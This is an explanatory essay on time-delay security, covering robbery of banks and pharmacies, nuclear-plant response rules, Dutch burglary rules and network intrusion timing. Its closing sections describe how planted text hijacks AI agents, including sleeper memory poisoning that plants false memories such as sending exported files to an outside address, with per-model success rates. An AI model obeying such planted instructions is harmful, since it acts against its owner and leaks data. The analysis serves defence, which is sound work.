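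Grandjean found little sign that robbers had moved to post offices or railway stations, and he gave a good reason why they might not have. An average bank robbery brought in about 120,000 Swiss francs, compared with 28,000 at a post office and 12,000 at a station. But he based this finding on each target's share of all robberies, which hides a large increase in the number of robberies. The shares imply that post office robberies rose from about 21 in 1979 to 48 in 1985, while bank robberies rose from about 33 to 46. Robbery was increasing generally, so these figures neither prove displacement nor rule it out.

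The strongest evidence of displacement concerns security guards. In *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2019) tracked robberies and the hiring and firing of guards at Italian banks from 2000 to 2009. Hiring a guard reduced a bank's chance of being robbed by 35–40%, but over half of the robberies it prevented there moved to nearby banks without guards. Robberies did not increase at nearby banks with guards.

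A time-delay safe is less visible than a uniformed guard, so robbers may not know to avoid it unless there is a sign. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni cite a similar contrast in car theft, where hidden tracking devices reduced thefts of all cars, but visible ones in Mexico seemed to divert thieves to cars without them. A sign on one pharmacy could likewise send a robber to the one next door. This favors rules like British Columbia's, which cover every pharmacy, although a robber can still try a different kind of business.

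#### Why displacement is hard to measure

Displaced robberies are hard to detect. After the TAB introduced its cash boxes, robberies of Victoria's betting offices fell by about 29 a year. Even if all 29 had moved to other businesses, few researchers would have noticed the increase, because the state's yearly total for commercial premises ranged from 262 to 437.

Researchers also have to decide in advance where to look for displaced crime. Someone who gives up robbing banks may start robbing shops in the next town or selling drugs, and Clarke and colleagues thought it almost impossible to check every alternative crime. Neighbouring businesses are hard to compare because they tend to face the same local robbers and buy security at the same time. Robbers may also avoid a whole street because one shop on it has become harder to rob, and the drop in robberies at neighbouring shops can cancel out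 displacement in the figures.

### Does a delay make robbers more violent?

Staff often fear that the delay will lead to violence. One pharmacist told the Alberta College of Pharmacy that he had worried about armed robbers waiting around for his new safe to open, until he read about the results in British Columbia and the United States. But the main published results from those places cover the number of robberies, not how often robbers hurt someone during a delay. Green says that time-delay safes don't escalate violence, but gives no figures.

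The individual cases are hard to interpret. The injury in Rochester came after the robbers heard about the delay, but also after the manager had locked himself in. The Texas crew tied people up while they waited, but in a similar California robbery, two masked men tied up the only employee and left in about two minutes. Robbers may therefore restrain staff whether or not there is a delay.

There are better figures for bulletproof screens. In Grandjean's study, robbers injured, assaulted, tied up or took hostage at least one victim in 39% of robberies where screens protected the tellers, compared with 61% where they did not. Robberies at screened banks succeeded less than 37% of the time, compared with more than 89% elsewhere. Grandjean quotes a study of 900 West German bank robberies that found no increase in violence, though it acknowledged that the new security might have led some robbers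 to take hostages.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing presents the German experience as more worrying, because robbers took hostages in 17% of robberies at German banks with barriers, but it gives no figure for banks without them. Since 85% of robbed German banks had barriers, 17% may be close to the rate for German bank robberies in general.

Evidence about barriers applies only partly to time-delay safes. A barrier keeps the robber away from the teller, which probably explains some of the reduction in injuries, whereas a delay keeps them together for longer. But a barrier also gives the robber a reason to seize a customer, because the teller can still pass him the money. With a time-delay safe, nobody can hand over the contents at once, so taking a hostage gains him nothing unless he is willing to wait.

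A delay could make each robbery more dangerous and still reduce the number of people hurt. If robberies fell by 83%, as in the estimate for Vancouver, the risk of injury in each remaining robbery would have to rise almost sixfold before total injuries increased. With a 30% fall, the low end of that estimate, the risk would have to rise by about 43%. The robbers who still come may also be more dangerous to begin with, so a higher injury rate after a business installs a safe would not by itself show that the delay had provoked them.

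## Is delay worth anything without detection and response?

Engineers who design security for nuclear plants treat a delay as worthless until somebody has noticed the attack, and from then on it has to last longer than the guards take to arrive. This rule suits attackers who will keep going until someone stops them. Many robbers and burglars give up sooner, so a delay can protect a pharmacy or a house even if nobody notices the attack or help would arrive too late.

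### The rule for high-security sites

Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, explain the rule for companies that want to build American reactors. They wrote the manual at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory with decades of experience in protecting such sites. They divide protection into detection, delay and response, and argue that any delay before detection "is of no value" because it gives the guards no extra time. Guards can interrupt an attack only if:

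T_R > T_G

T_R is the delay the attacker still faces when someone detects him. T_G is the time the guards need to receive the alarm, collect their weapons and reach him in sufficient numbers.

Suppose a barrier takes 10 minutes to break through and the guards need eight minutes to respond.

| Detection | Delay remaining | Guards arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the attack starts | 10 minutes | Minute 8 | Two minutes before he gets through |
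| Minute 2 | 8 minutes | Minute 10 | Just as he gets through |
| Minute 5 | 5 minutes | Minute 13 | Three minutes too late |

The barrier and the guards are the same in each row, but detection at minute five is too late to stop the attack. The site could fix this by moving its sensor to the outside of the barrier, cutting the response to less than five minutes, or adding more than three minutes of delay behind the sensor. Adding the same delay in front of the sensor would not stop the attack.

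Whitehead and colleagues call the last place where detection still leaves enough time to respond the critical detection point. In this example, it comes just before minute two. A sensor beyond that point may help catch the attacker afterwards, but it won't help the guards interrupt him. If a sensor at the start detects half of all intruders and another at minute five detects the rest, every intruder is detected but the guards interrupt only half. Two sensors at the start, each with an independent 50% chance of detecting an intruder, would raise the chance of interruption to 75%, because 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.

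An attacker can exploit the rule too. He can ignore the sensors and rush to finish before the guards arrive, or move slowly to avoid detection. Whitehead and colleagues tell planners to assume the worst combination, in which he sneaks as far as the critical detection point and rushes from there. They also warn against spending heavily on one obstacle when there is an easier way in, as when a vault door that resists explosives for several minutes is set in a wall that hand tools could breach in seconds.

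A time-delay safe can meet the rule more easily than most barriers. Entering the duress code starts the countdown and the call for help together, so the whole delay counts. The ordinary code starts the countdown without alerting anyone outside. If the delay is 15 minutes and police are eight minutes away, someone then has almost seven minutes to raise the alarm for police to arrive before the safe opens.

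British Columbia's five-minute minimum delay for pharmacy safes is too short under the rule wherever police take eight minutes to arrive. Yet robberies of Vancouver's pharmacies fell by an estimated 83% after the safes and other measures were introduced. If the delay contributed, it probably deterred robbers or made them leave early, rather than keeping them there until the police came.

#### Why security engineers discount deterrence

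Mary Lynn Garcia, who spent her career at Sandia and wrote a leading textbook on physical protection, gives deterrence little weight. She argued in an interview with Purvis (2013), *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, that some attackers are too determined or too mentally unstable to be deterred. An owner who has never been attacked also doesn't learn whether his security would work. And if the attacker picks a target down the street instead, society gains nothing, even if the owner is content.

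Her advice for small shops follows the same rule. If the police take 20 minutes to arrive, the shop needs more than 20 minutes of delay. A shop that can't afford that much delay can leave the register empty overnight.

Garcia's view makes sense for a nuclear plant, where a single successful attack could be a catastrophe. But a pharmacy chain faces many robbers, most of whom do limited harm, so a measure that keeps four in five away is valuable even if it would not stop the fifth. Her point about attackers moving to another target applies to both, though the evidence that robbers do this is mixed.

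### Alarms without delay

Banks have often had the opposite problem, with good detection but too little delay. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 98% of the American banks robbed in 2001 had alarms, and alarms do not appear to reduce robbery.

The 98% figure doesn't show this by itself. If nearly every bank has an alarm, nearly every robbed bank will have one, whether or not alarms deter anyone. Research on how robbers think is more informative. As early as 1986, researchers found that alarms didn't deter robbers, who expected to be gone before anyone set off the alarm or before the police arrived.

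*Bank Robbery* (Weisel, 2007), the full version of the Center's guide, cites a 1986 study as finding that alarms led to an arrest in only about 6% of robberies. Police eventually solved nearly 60%, so most arrests must have come from something else, such as photographs or tips.

The average Italian bank robbery lasted a little over four minutes. If the police need eight minutes to arrive, they come almost four minutes too late even when the alarm is triggered in the first second. Many alarms come later than that or not at all. The security company Pinkerton, using FBI data, reports that the alarm was triggered in 73% of American bank robberies between 2019 and 2023.

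If the money is behind a 15-minute delay, an alarm can bring the police in time even if an employee waits several minutes to press it. But this matters only when the robber wants what is in the safe. Security Magazine reports that the FBI's figures for one quarter included only six thefts from a vault or safe, and that more than half of the crimes involved a note handed to an employee. Time-delay locks may be one reason so few robbers try the safe.

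Banks may also not want the police to arrive while the robber is still inside. Some employees wait until he has left to press the alarm, partly because they fear that police will trap him inside with staff and customers and that he will turn violent. Guards at a nuclear plant are supposed to confront an attacker before he reaches his target, but the same confrontation at a bank could become a siege. The safest outcome for a bank is that the robber expects the police and leaves before they arrive, an effect Garcia thought a site should not rely on.

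### A robbery that nobody reported

Three masked men who robbed a dispensary (a shop that usually sells cannabis products) in Ambridge, Pennsylvania, had far more time. According to WPXI's *Pizza delivery driver walks in on armed robbery happening at Beaver County* (2026), they drew guns in daylight, made employee Nicodemus Sabo and a customer lie on the floor, and ransacked the shop for about 20 minutes. Sabo said the men tied up both victims and locked them in a back room, and that the robbery lasted nearly 30 minutes.

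Nothing in WPXI's account suggests that anyone called for help during that time. The police heard about the robbery only after Sabo's brother arrived, about three minutes after the robbers had left, and untied the victims. The half-hour is Sabo's estimate, and time may seem to pass slowly to someone lying on a floor at gunpoint. But even if he overestimated by ten minutes, police eight minutes away could have arrived well before the robbers left if they had known.

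A pizza delivery driver walked in during the robbery. By Sabo's account, she asked the man behind the counter, who was holding a gun, whether it was normal to wear a mask in such hot weather. She apparently did not realise what was happening. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) warn in a presentation on physical security that a sensor alarm does not count as detection until someone has assessed it and recognised a threat. The driver's visit shows that this also applies to human witnesses.

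A time-delay safe would have done little to stop these robbers if they had made Sabo enter the ordinary code before they tied him up, because even a 15-minute delay would have ended while they were still there. A duress code might have brought the police if he had remembered it and dared to use it. The Italian estimates of arrest risk per minute would have been a poor guide to these men's risk, because they controlled nearly everyone who could have raised the alarm.

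The dispensary has since added a secured entry room with a buzzer and a camera, where customers must show identification. This gives staff a chance to spot a robber before he reaches them. It may work better than a longer delay against robbers who tie people up, though a robber with valid identification and no mask could still get in.

### Minutes of resistance against burglars

A safe has to withstand force to keep burglars out, and Underwriters' Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates safes by how long they do so. A safe rated TL-15 has resisted testers with hand and power tools for 15 minutes. "TL" stands for "tool" and doesn't refer to time locks or delay timers. The clock runs only while someone is working on the safe, so a real burglar, who has to rest and change tools, should need longer.

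Under the detection rule, such a rating is the time available for someone to respond. If a shop is empty from Saturday evening until Monday morning, a burglar has about 36 hours, so a 15-minute safe gives little protection unless an alarm brings somebody. European standards rate doors and windows in a similar way, but for much shorter times. The class usually used for homes requires about three minutes of resistance to simple tools.

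Three minutes is shorter than almost any police response time, so stronger doors and windows should be nearly useless for a house without an alarm. A change in Dutch law made it possible to test this prediction. From January 1, 1999, builders could get a permit for a new home only if they used certified burglary-resistant locks and frames on the doors and windows that burglars could easily reach.

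Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-In Security Reduce Crime?*, compared homes completed before and after the rule took effect. Homes took about two years to build, so they treated 2001 as the first year of homes with the new security. Their data came from national crime surveys between 2005 and 2008, in which 9,784 respondents lived in homes completed between 1993 and 2005. In outline, their model was:

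burglary in the past two years = δ × (home completed in 2001 or later) + household, home and neighbourhood characteristics + province + survey year + error

The estimate of δ was −0.56 percentage points, a 26% fall from the 2.15% of households in older homes that had suffered a burglary with loss of property. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 5% to 45% for that fall.

The design has a clear advantage over most research on home security. People who fear burglary buy more locks and alarms, which can make security look useless or even harmful. Vollaard and van Ours knew of no study showing that alarms reduce burglary on their own, and most studies found more burglary in homes with alarms. Under the Dutch rule, whether a home got the stronger doors depended on when it was completed, and few buyers seem to have known or cared about the doors.

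Homes built many years apart may differ in other ways, though. The most convincing comparison is therefore between homes built just before and just after the change, but it is also the least precise.

| Years of completion compared | Estimated change (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2005 | −0.56 | 0.20 |
| 1996–2005 | −0.55 | 0.26 |
| 1997–2004 | −0.62 | 0.36 |
| 1998–2003 | −0.47 | 0.52 |
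| 1999–2002 | −0.85 | 0.50 |

All five estimates point to a fall in burglary, but the last three are not statistically significant. The estimate also loses its significance when the model includes the age of the home, because the homes with the new security were also the newest. The rule probably did reduce burglary, but the exact figure is uncertain. Vollaard and van Ours put the benefit at €460 per home over 75 years, only slightly more than the cost of €430, so the rule would not have paid for itself if burglary had fallen by less than about 24%.

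#### Burglars still tried

The stronger doors and windows don't seem to have stopped burglars from trying. The share of households reporting either a burglary or an attempt was 4.32% in the older homes and 4.12% in the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Subtracting the completed burglaries leaves 2.17% and 2.51% reporting only a failed attempt. Burglars therefore succeeded at about half of the older homes they tried, but only 39% of the newer ones.

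This looks much more like interdiction than deterrence. Vollaard and van Ours suggest that burglars couldn't easily tell which homes had better security until they tried to break in.

#### Did the burglaries move elsewhere?

Vollaard and van Ours found no clear evidence of displacement, but their tests were too weak to rule it out. They checked whether older homes suffered more burglary where a larger share of the surrounding homes were new. In a municipality where 10% of homes are new, the two-year burglary rate of older homes would have risen by about 0.06 percentage points if every prevented burglary had moved to an older home in the same municipality. The study estimates a rise of about 0.09 points, with a margin of error of more than 0.3, which is consistent with either complete displacement or none.

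The results for other thefts are similar. Bicycle theft near the newer homes was 0.33 percentage points a year higher, and theft from cars was 0.28 points higher. Neither increase is statistically significant, but each is as large as the yearly fall in burglary. However, if burglars discovered the better locks only after choosing a house, they would have had little reason to avoid new homes. Any displacement would then have come from burglars who failed at one house and tried another.

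#### Why did it work without alarms?

Only 17% of the homes had a burglar alarm, both before and after the change, so responders can't explain most of the effect. A burglar forcing a window makes noise, and he doesn't know whether a neighbour has heard it or when the occupants will return. He may leave after a minute or two even if nobody has noticed him. Households that had a lot of contact with their neighbours reported somewhat fewer burglaries, which fits this explanation, though the link was weak.

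Burglars may also have lacked the tools or skill to get in. In that case, the number of minutes matters less than the kind of attack the frame can withstand. Or they may have left because an easier house was close by. The Dutch data can't separate these explanations.

The engineers' rule needs a second condition for ordinary criminals. A delay can succeed by lasting until responders arrive or by lasting longer than the attacker is willing to keep trying. A saboteur at a nuclear plant may keep trying until guards stop him, so only the first condition helps. Some burglars evidently give up within minutes, though others still got into the newer homes, perhaps through doors and windows the occupants had left unlocked.

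### Schwartau's rule for computers

Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, applied the same reasoning to computer networks. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, published it in a computer security journal and then expanded it into a book. He gave a short version in Times Higher Education in 2000. Companies, he argued, relied on a "fortress mentality" and trusted firewalls to keep everyone out, although attackers eventually get through any wall. He proposed that they measure security in time instead:

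P > D + R

A network is safe when P > D + R, where P is protection time (how long the defences hold), D is the time taken to detect the attack, and R is the time taken to react and stop it. This is Sandia's rule in another form. With a 10-minute barrier and an eight-minute response, the network is safe if detection is immediate (10 > 0 + 8) but not if it comes at minute five (10 < 5 + 8).

The method was already familiar in physical security. Bennett's *EASI* (1977) had described how to use a hand-held programmable calculator to work out the chance of interrupting an attacker in time. Schwartau's version is simpler and is still taught. The legal technology magazine Peer to Peer (2025) explains it with the example of a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert police who are five minutes away, so the bank needs more than seven minutes of protection.

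The formula is only as reliable as the three numbers in it, and Schwartau himself called protection "unmeasurable". A laboratory can time how long a safe withstands drills, but a network's defences may hold for months and then fail in seconds once someone finds a flaw. An attacker can also practise on his own copy of the software, so the actual attack may take almost no time.

Schwartau proposed relying less on protection and speeding up detection and reaction. If P is zero, the formula can't be satisfied, but D + R still measures exposure time, his term for how long the intruder is free to do damage. In a later example, he imagined a jewellery shop with no protection, where detection and police response together took 121 seconds. A program may be able to copy or delete far more in that time than a thief can carry away, so a short exposure is less reassuring on a network than in a shop.

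Detection time is hard to measure too. Defenders can calculate it only for intrusions they eventually discover, so an average leaves out those still undiscovered, some of which may have lasted a long time, and makes detection look faster than it is. Sandia's engineers avoid part of this problem by giving each sensor a probability of detecting the attacker, whereas Schwartau's formula uses a single detection time, D, and doesn't account for attacks that are never detected.

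A quick response can also come too late. Blocking an intruder's connection stops him from taking more, but it doesn't retrieve the files he has already copied.

*Book review. Time Based Security* approves of the concept but criticizes Schwartau for giving no practical method for applying it to a working network. It recommends the book to managers and expects technical readers to question its claims. This assessment seems fair. The formula helps show that a stronger wall is no substitute for someone watching it, but if a company guesses the values of P, D and R, the result will also be a guess.

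P is much easier to know when it is a fixed delay. A 15-minute safe delay lasts 15 minutes unless someone bypasses it or breaks the safe open, and a hold on an AI agent's payment could be just as exact. The defender then has a definite deadline for noticing the attack and cancelling the payment.

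## Do remote attackers, including those who hijack AI agents, face any time pressure?

Remote attackers face some time pressure, but less than robbers do. A remote attacker who stays too long is more likely to lose access than to go to prison, as a robber might. Intruders who want a ransom still tend to move quickly, while spies stay hidden for months. Someone who hijacks an AI agent with planted text may have the least reason to hurry, because he doesn't have to be connected when the agent acts on it.

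### The robber's pressures at a distance

Someone who breaks into a computer network faces few of the pressures on a robber waiting for a safe to open, and someone who plants text for an AI agent to read faces even fewer.

| Pressure on a robber | Network intruder | Hijacker of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| He must be there in person | Absent | Absent, and he may not even need a connection |
| His chance of arrest grows while he waits | Weak; he mainly risks losing access | Weak; he mainly risks losing one agent among many |
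| He must frighten someone into complying | Absent from most break-ins, though phone fraud has an equivalent | Absent |
| He needs money now | Unclear, and probably varies | Unclear |
| He can rob only one place at a time | Mostly absent | Absent |

A robber has to be at the scene, so he must either wait for the safe to open or leave. A remote attacker can request a payment, do something else and check the next morning whether it went through. Someone who hijacks an AI agent may not need to check at all. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on AI assistants in which the attacker took no part in the conversation where the harm occurred.

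Police catch some remote attackers, but a victim who discovers one can't have him arrested on the spot. The attacker loses his access at that moment, but he can often replace it cheaply. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) found that brokers typically charge about $700 for access through an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. Mastrobuoni and Rivers's uncertain estimate is that the median Italian bank robber would have paid about €285,000 to avoid his prison sentence.

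An attacker who is discovered when he has nearly finished can lose a potential ransom as well as the price of a password, so he has a reason to avoid discovery. Most of that loss would be money he hasn't yet received. The median ransom in Verizon's data was $139,875, although 69% of victims paid nothing.

The Northampton gang had to beat a combination out of the cashier, but a hijacked agent cooperates without coercion. Phone fraud is closer to robbery because the caller has to keep an employee convinced, and a delay gives the employee time to ring a colleague. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, attributes 11% of intrusions to voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving him access.

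Ransomware gangs coerce people too, but only after the attack, when the victim is the one short of time. Hylender and colleagues think gangs try to cause as much disruption as possible to pressure businesses into paying. In *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos reviewed its own cases and found that stolen data became public within 19.5 days in nearly half of the ransomware cases with confirmed theft.

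The St. Louis robbers told interviewers that they needed money urgently. It is harder to tell whether remote attackers do, because the security companies' figures come from victims' systems and contain little about attackers' finances. Hylender and colleagues checked whether organisations that ransomware gangs named as victims had suffered earlier password leaks. Among those with a leak in the previous year, half had one within the last 95 days, and the other half had only older known leaks. Stolen passwords may therefore go unused for months, though an earlier leak may not have caused the attack.

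Hylender and colleagues also argue that shrinking ransoms push gangs to attack more victims. That financial pressure would make an attacker start more attacks, but it wouldn't give him a reason to give up on one that made him wait.

A robber who waits 15 minutes loses time he could have spent robbing someone else, but a remote attacker can use software to work on many targets at once. The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that attackers had put malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. According to its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), one criminal group compromised more than 300 software components in a single day.

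Attacking many targets at once creates a pressure that a lone robber doesn't face, because each extra target adds another chance that somebody will notice. Suppose the same text hijacks 100 agents, and each owner independently has a 1% chance of spotting it within a day. The chance that at least one owner spots it that day is about 63%. The attacker may then lose all 100 agents if that owner warns the others, but otherwise he loses only the agents whose owners spotted the text themselves.

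### How long do intruders stay, and how fast do they move?

Mandiant, Sophos, CrowdStrike and Verizon all publish figures on intruders, but they see different attacks. Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Sophos used 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, and 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees. CrowdStrike hunts for intruders on its customers' systems, and its latest threat-hunting report includes automated attacks, which earlier editions left out. Verizon pools more than 31,000 incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigators.

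All four companies sell security services, so they have an interest in making attackers look fast or hard to find. Their figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions.

Sophos found a median of three days between the start of an attack and its detection. Mandiant's median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Sophos' customers tend to be smaller, and 69% of its cases came from customers whose systems it was already monitoring, which probably explains much of the gap. Mandiant (2026) links its increase to more long-running intrusions in its caseload, so the typical attacker may not have become more patient.

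Mandiant found that the median intrusion lasted 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intruders using one spying tool stayed for nearly 400 days. A long stay can even help such an intruder, because many companies delete their logs after 90 days, including the record of how he got in.

These medians allow a rough comparison between intruders and the bank robber. Half of all intrusions are discovered by the median time, and the table assumes that the chance of discovery stays the same throughout an intrusion.

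| Median time before detection | Chance of discovery in 15 minutes | Chance of discovery in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (Sophos, all cases) | 0.24% | 21% |
| 14 days (Mandiant, all cases) | 0.05% | 5% |
| 122 days (Mandiant, espionage) | 0.006% | 0.6% |

A robber had about a 13% chance of being arrested during a 15-minute wait, according to the Italian figures. A remote intruder's chance of being discovered in that time is about one-fiftieth as high, even on the figures least favourable to him, and discovery is much less serious than arrest.

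The chance of discovery probably isn't constant, though. In Sophos' cases, intruders took data about 79 hours after the attack began, and detection followed less than two hours later. Some of those attackers will have revealed themselves with a ransom demand, but the pattern also suggests that defenders notice an intruder's actions more readily than his presence. The risk of discovery may therefore be lower than in the table for an intruder who is only waiting, and higher for one who has just requested a large payment.

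#### Minutes to spread, and a preference for the night

Criminals often move quickly once inside a network. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system in that network. It averaged 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, and the shortest was 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes. Sophos found that attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to target Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who can log in to what.

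The speed in these figures does not necessarily mean that attackers are under time pressure, because attackers with ready-made tools move quickly either way. A 27-second breakout almost certainly relied on software prepared in advance. Mandiant found that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

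The Italian study tried to measure how much bank robbers dislike waiting, but none of the security companies' figures measures this for remote attackers. Sophos plausibly suggests that competition with defenders may make attackers hurry and so become easier to detect.

Attackers also seem to choose when to strike. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware launches and 79% of data thefts happened outside the victim's business hours. But nights and weekends make up about 70% of the week if business hours run from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, so attacks at random times would also produce a high percentage. Better evidence comes from 321 cases since 2023 in which Sophos could tell when the attack started. Of these, 37% started between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., which is only 17% of the day.

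The attackers may have wanted to act while nobody was watching, or they may have been working ordinary hours in a distant time zone. Either way, an AI agent may well receive a suspicious request while its owner is asleep.

#### Why both speed and patience make sense

A gang that is ready to encrypt a company's files gains nothing by waiting. At the rate implied by Sophos' median, each extra day would reduce its expected ransom by about 21%.

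A spy collects more the longer he stays. Suppose he copies 10 files a day and has a 10% chance of discovery each day. He can expect about 10 days of access and 100 files. If copying only five a day reduces the daily risk to 2%, he can expect about 50 days and 250 files. In Mandiant's cases, Kutscher distinguishes criminals who want an immediate effect from spies who want to stay. Among the more complex intrusions in Verizon's data, 88% of the breaches had a financial motive and 12% involved espionage.

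Someone who hijacks an agent could want a single payment or long-term access to information. If he wants a payment, he would prefer to get it immediately, but a delay may not deter him. Suppose the owner's system holds the payment for 24 hours and there is a 21% chance of discovery in that time. He still has a 79% chance of getting the money, and if he fails, he loses little except the payment and perhaps control of the agent.

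A robber facing a 13% chance of arrest has better odds but more reason to leave, because failure means prison. A hold can therefore do less to deter a remote attacker than to interdict the attack. Interdiction depends on the owner noticing the request and cancelling it, and the chance of that could be far higher than 21% if someone checks every request.

### Do warnings make intruders leave sooner?

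The best experimental evidence on whether remote intruders feel any time pressure comes from honeypots, which are computers that researchers set up for people to attack. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon and colleagues describe two honeypot experiments that tested how intruders responded to a warning banner. One used 86 computers, and the other used 502 and recorded 3,768 intrusions.

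Intruders who saw the banner stayed for a significantly shorter time, though it did not make them leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that an offender still commits the crime but limits it to reduce his risk. A robber who takes what is in the till and leaves before the safe opens does something similar.

So at least some remote intruders behaved as if staying longer was dangerous. On return visits to the same computer, the banner shortened their stays less if the computer had a fast internet connection. A fast connection makes a hijacked computer more useful for sending spam or attacking other machines, for example, so these intruders may have thought it worth the extra risk.

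A shorter visit isn't necessarily less harmful, because an intruder could do the same damage faster. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of David Maimon's findings, the warning banner shortened both first and repeat visits. The Alliance also reports a later study in which a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed its file permissions. Together, the results suggest that a warning affects how long intruders stay more than what they do.

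Maimon told START, a University of Maryland research consortium that helped fund the banner study, that its conclusion should apply to most computers but not to government or financial networks, which attract more skilled intruders. A hijacked agent could also do a great deal of harm on those networks.

The banner experiments are also weak evidence about the effect of delay. The banners warned intruders but didn't make them wait, so the experiments can't show whether an intruder would give up when an action takes 15 minutes or a day. A banner works only on someone who reads it, and a person who planted text on a web page last month and isn't connected to the agent will never see a warning on the owner's computer.

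### How can planted text keep control of an agent?

Text planted in a web page, a shared document or an email has no effect until an agent reads it. That can take days, and the attacker has nothing to do in the meantime. If the agent has no memory, the text usually affects only the conversation or task in which the agent reads it.

Many assistants now keep a memory between sessions so that users don't have to repeat their preferences or re-explain a project. A hijacker can exploit this by getting the assistant to store something false, an attack Pulipaka and colleagues call sleeper memory poisoning. In their mildest example, a marketing page plants a false memory that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, which then affects the assistant's shopping advice. In a more serious one, the false memory is that the user always wants exported files sent to a particular outside address.

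The attack has to succeed at three steps:

chance of success = chance that the assistant stores the false memory × chance that it later retrieves it × chance that it then acts on it

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If the chances are 95%, 80% and 70%, for example, the attack succeeds 53% of the time. A defender can therefore stop the attack at any of the three steps, including long after the assistant has read the planted text.

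Pulipaka and colleagues tested the storage step on 700 pairs, each with one document and one false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings, code and financial transcripts. For the later steps, they started a new conversation without the original document, so that only the memory could influence the assistant. The simulated attacker could not see or change the assistant's memory directly and took no part in the later conversation.

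GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 15 of the 200 tests aimed at an agent's actions, or 7.5%. When separate software managed the memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of attempts to influence the assistant's conversation. It succeeded in up to 66% of attempts to influence an agent's actions when the later task was close to the subject of the memory.

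Those rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because a user may never ask for anything related to the false memory. The experiments tested whether a memory carries over into a new session, not how many weeks it would last. Still, they show that an attack can continue after the original text is gone and the session has ended.

Other recent work supports this. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested a similar attack and found that shortening, summarising and ranking an agent's memories did not reliably remove malicious instructions. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting agents' memory, cites an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which a single use of an untrusted tool plants an instruction that takes effect only in a later session. *Bad Memory* (2026) examined injections into the plain text files that some agents use as memory and read at the start of each job. Success varied substantially with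 the model, the attacker's goal and the sequence of attacks.

One text can also reach many agents. Pulipaka and colleagues developed a single template that they could combine with different false memories and put into many kinds of documents. An attacker with such a template doesn't have to study each victim. A popular web page could expose every agent that visits it, so the attacker can succeed even if most attempts fail.

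### What can run out before the hijacker succeeds?

Someone who hijacks an AI agent remotely does not have to flee a crime scene, but he may still run out of time. The agent's session or credentials may expire, someone may remove the planted page or fix the weakness that lets its text control the agent, and the owner may notice the attack.

A hijacker's time is limited if the agent has no memory, because he loses control when the session ends unless the agent reads his text again. But a payment the agent has already requested may stay pending after the session closes, so a hold that outlasts the session does not by itself stop the payment.

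Credentials often last much longer than any likely hold. In one of Sophos' cases, a company was slow to reset passwords after a phishing attack, and a stolen login session still worked nearly a week later. Sophos gives 90 days as the default lifetime of such a session in Microsoft's login system, so a 24-hour hold would use up about 1% of it. Kutscher reports that attackers are collecting long-lived access tokens. Shorter lifetimes would give a thief a deadline, but they would do less against someone who hijacks an agent, because an agent that renews its own login would also renew the hijacker's access.

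A website's owner may delete the planted text, or newer messages may bury a planted email, before the agent reads it. It is unclear how long planted pages usually last. An attacker who uses his own website can leave the text up indefinitely. Once the agent has stored a false memory from a page, deleting the page no longer helps.

#### How long does a weakness last?

The evidence on how quickly attackers exploit ordinary software flaws seems contradictory. Mandiant estimates that attackers begin exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch comes out. CrowdStrike found that 88% of the attacks it saw in the first half of 2026 on flaws with a published demonstration came within 48 hours of the demonstration. But in Sophos' cases, the median time between a patch or warning and the attack was 322 days.

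Mandiant estimates when attackers start to use a flaw, whereas Sophos measured when they reached particular victims, who had often gone months without installing a patch. Sophos could identify the flaw in only 52 cases, and two-thirds of those involved the same flaw in SonicWall equipment, so its median may mostly reflect that one flaw.

Organisations are slow to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using. Hylender and colleagues found that a full fix took a median of 43 days, up from 32 days a year earlier, and that organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws in 2025. CyberScoop reports that this figure covers more than 13,000 organisations. Attackers who strike within 48 hours may be racing to get in before the flaws are fixed, but that time pressure would apply mainly to getting in. For an attacker already waiting for a payment, a 24-hour hold is short compared with a 43-day repair.

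For an AI agent, the nearest thing to a patch is a model or safeguard that resists the planted text. Replacing a model that stored almost every false memory with one that stored 7.5% would remove most of the opportunity. But a newer model isn't always safer. GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4, which stored the false memory in more than 97% of tests. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences weakened the attack but failed on other models or when the attacker adapted.

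#### How long will the owner fail to notice?

The owner may notice the attack before the stolen credential expires or the weakness is fixed. Sophos' median was two days for customers it was already monitoring and five days for organisations that called in its emergency team. Sophos sells the monitoring, and organisations that pay for it may be more careful in other ways, but it makes sense that monitoring would help them notice sooner. Even so, only 52% of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations had first found the evidence themselves.

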